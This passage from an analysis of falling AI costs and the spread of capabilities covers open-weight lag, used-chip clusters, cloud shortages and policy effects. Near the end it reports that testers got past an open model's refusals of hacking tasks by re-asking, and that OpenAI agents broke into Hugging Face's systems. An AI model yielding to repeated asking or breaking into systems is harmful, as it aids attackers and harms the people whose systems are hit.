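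The gap does close on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing. But in contests such as trading or lawsuits, a small advantage can be worth a lot because the value comes from beating an opponent. Cheap legal AI would help someone with a simple contract question more than someone suing a company that can afford a better model.

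Pilz and colleagues first assumed that people can use only the models they train themselves, then relaxed this assumption because developers also sell access to their models or publish the parameters. A later essay in the newsletter Interconnects describes much the same pattern among published models. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops enormously, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

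### How long open models take to catch up

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones directly measures diffusion, because it doesn't depend on cost estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists measurements of this lag.

| Models compared with the best closed models | Lag | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
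| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

In May 2026 the general gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap's increase from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind.

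The gaming-chip figure is more than a year old, but it is the latest that Epoch AI lists. It covers chips such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. In July 2025 a model from LG that fits on such a chip scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to tests.

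Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar lag in hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test specific skills. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

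AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, 4 months later | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 5 months later | $0.28 |

The smaller drop, 2.5-fold in four months, equals about 15-fold a year. Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, and tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones. Still, the figures give no sign that hacking ability is getting cheaper more slowly than other abilities.

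Open models may not match the latest advances as quickly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI cautions that the measured lag doesn't predict when open models will match them. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

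### Second-hand chips

Old chips are another route to cheap AI. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia's V100, which cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018, sold for about $60 on eBay in March 2026. The A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. A price floor based on what the V100 cost to make or buy would have been above $60.

Cao and colleagues built a 128-chip V100 cluster entirely from used parts and ran it for a year. It cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. Only eight of the 58 faults they recorded that year required new parts.

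Whether the cluster produces cheap tokens depends on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it processed 224,000 tokens a second, mostly input, and cost less per token than any newer chip tested. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the old chips used so much electricity that most of this advantage disappeared.

| Model with 70 billion parameters | 128 used V100s | Eight new B200s |
|---|---|---|
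| Tokens per second | 1,512 | 37,045 |
| Electricity per million tokens, China | $0.07 | $0.002 |
| Electricity per million tokens, US | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Hardware and electricity over five years, China | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Hardware and electricity over five years, US | $0.24 | $0.11 |

The comparison favours the old cluster because it includes the price of only the V100 chips but of the whole B200 server. Including the rest of the $22,000 cluster raises its cost to about $0.16 per million tokens in China and $0.29 in the US. Used A100s were cheaper than either, at $0.04 to $0.05.

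Electricity limits how cheaply a particular old chip can run, but a newer chip or a smaller model gets below that limit. Someone with $22,000 and a small open model can already process billions of tokens a day, and neither a developer nor a cloud company can cut off their access.

### When money is not the limit

The formula gives the date when a buyer can afford a capability. Access also requires someone to sell or publish the model, chips to run it on and rules that allow it, so the buyer gets access only when all four conditions are met. If the security search becomes affordable in three years but every developer that can offer it holds the model back for four, the buyer waits four years.

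Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in autumn 2026 that the large blocks of capacity that customers book in advance at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, were largely sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* adds that customers had also bought "a good chunk" of 2028. AWS keeps some capacity for customers who pay as they go, but users told InfoQ that even ordinary servers were hard to get. A hospital that wants a large cluster next year may be unable to get one from AWS even at twice the list price.

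Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than capacity to produce them. But the shortage may be easing in parts of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden server surplus in the last weeks of 2026. That fits the late-November fall in B300 rents, although average rents for most chips rose that month. Both reports can be right, because large customers booked AWS's capacity long ago, while smaller sellers have to find buyers now.

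Developers can also decide not to sell. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers can still buy the existing models, but the newest capabilities have no price for most people, so a forecast based on cost can't be used to predict when those people will get them.

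Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). When costs fall tenfold a year, a six-week delay postpones access by only as much as a 30% rise in cost would.

Other restrictions depend on who the customer is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of similar risks. According to Epoch AI's data, licences restrict how people may use a few open models, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, but most of the leading open models have no such restriction. Under the new US licence rule, some Chinese companies can't legally rent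 the chips at any price.

### Policies that rely on high cost

If governments expect high costs to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, a false floor can make them complacent. Suppose the $50,000 search finds flaws that a criminal could exploit. Officials who believe the price cannot fall below $500 might prepare only for organised groups. If there is no such floor, the search would cost $5,000 after one year at the faster rate, $500 after two and $50 after three. A law that takes three years to pass would then come when almost anyone could afford the search.

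Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for only about $1,000 each. Browser makers publish a fix's code before users receive the update, so attackers have time to work out the flaw. If the cost falls at the rates in the example, the same attack will cost $10 to $40 in two years. Delivering updates sooner after publishing the fix would protect users whatever the attack costs.

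High costs still delay the spread of AI capabilities, and the delay is useful if people prepare during it. Since the largest developers usually reach dangerous capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments oversee them closely and require them to test their models and share what they learn before others catch up. Defenders can also use the strongest models to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do. Measured lags suggest that this period lasts about four to seven months for hacking, much less than most governments need to write a rule. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes more broadly that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

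Defence doesn't always benefit as much as attack from better models. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic substance that a weaker model helped to design. They argue that governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities directly and prepare for them before they exist.

Publishing a model's parameters removes most of the other safeguards. Closed developers can monitor use, ban customers and withdraw a model, but nobody can recall a published one. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro offered little resistance. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks apparently doesn't cover open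 models.

Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's point is strongest for organisations that update their systems slowly, as many hospitals, schools and local governments do. Delangue's argument is more convincing for companies with skilled engineers, such as Hugging Face.

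Requiring registration for a few dangerous capabilities restricts far fewer people than closing whole models, though it may exclude small defenders who can't easily prove who they are. It works only until an open model catches up, so a government that adopts it has to use the months before then to strengthen defences.

### Policies to widen access

An overestimated price floor makes expanding access to AI look more expensive than it will be. For example, a government that wants to provide 10,000 schools with an AI tutor that costs $5,000 a school today would expect to spend more in future years than it will need to.

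| Way of planning the next five years | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Five-year contract at today's price | $250 million |
| Yearly purchases, assuming a floor of $2,500 a school | $150 million |
| Yearly purchases, if cost falls fivefold a year | $62 million |
| Yearly purchases, if cost falls tenfold a year | $56 million |

An official who assumes there is a floor would budget about two and a half times too much, and so might cancel the programme. If there is no floor, almost all of the cost comes in the first year, so waiting a year would save most of the money, but pupils would go without the tutor that year.

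When capacity is scarce, a government that buys compute year by year may find that other customers have already booked the chips, so a long contract can be worth a higher price. A contract that reserves capacity but resets the price every year would reduce both this risk and the risk of being locked into a price that turns out too high, if a provider were willing to sign one.

The falling figures are also for a tutor that stays as good as today's. Richer schools will probably buy better ones as they appear, just as OpenRouter's customers moved to better models in 2025 instead of paying less. The richer schools will gain little if the tutor teaches basic arithmetic and is soon about as good as it needs to be, but a better tutor may matter when pupils compete for university places, however good the cheap one is. A programme that aims for equal access therefore needs a budget that keeps up with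 the price of the best models, which can't be predicted from the price of a fixed capability.

Open-weight models make AI more accessible in ways that price doesn't capture. AISI points out that users can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear. A school system or clinic that runs one on its own chips may pay more per token than a cloud customer, especially if the chips are old, but it can keep using the model even if a developer pauses sales or a cloud company runs out of capacity.
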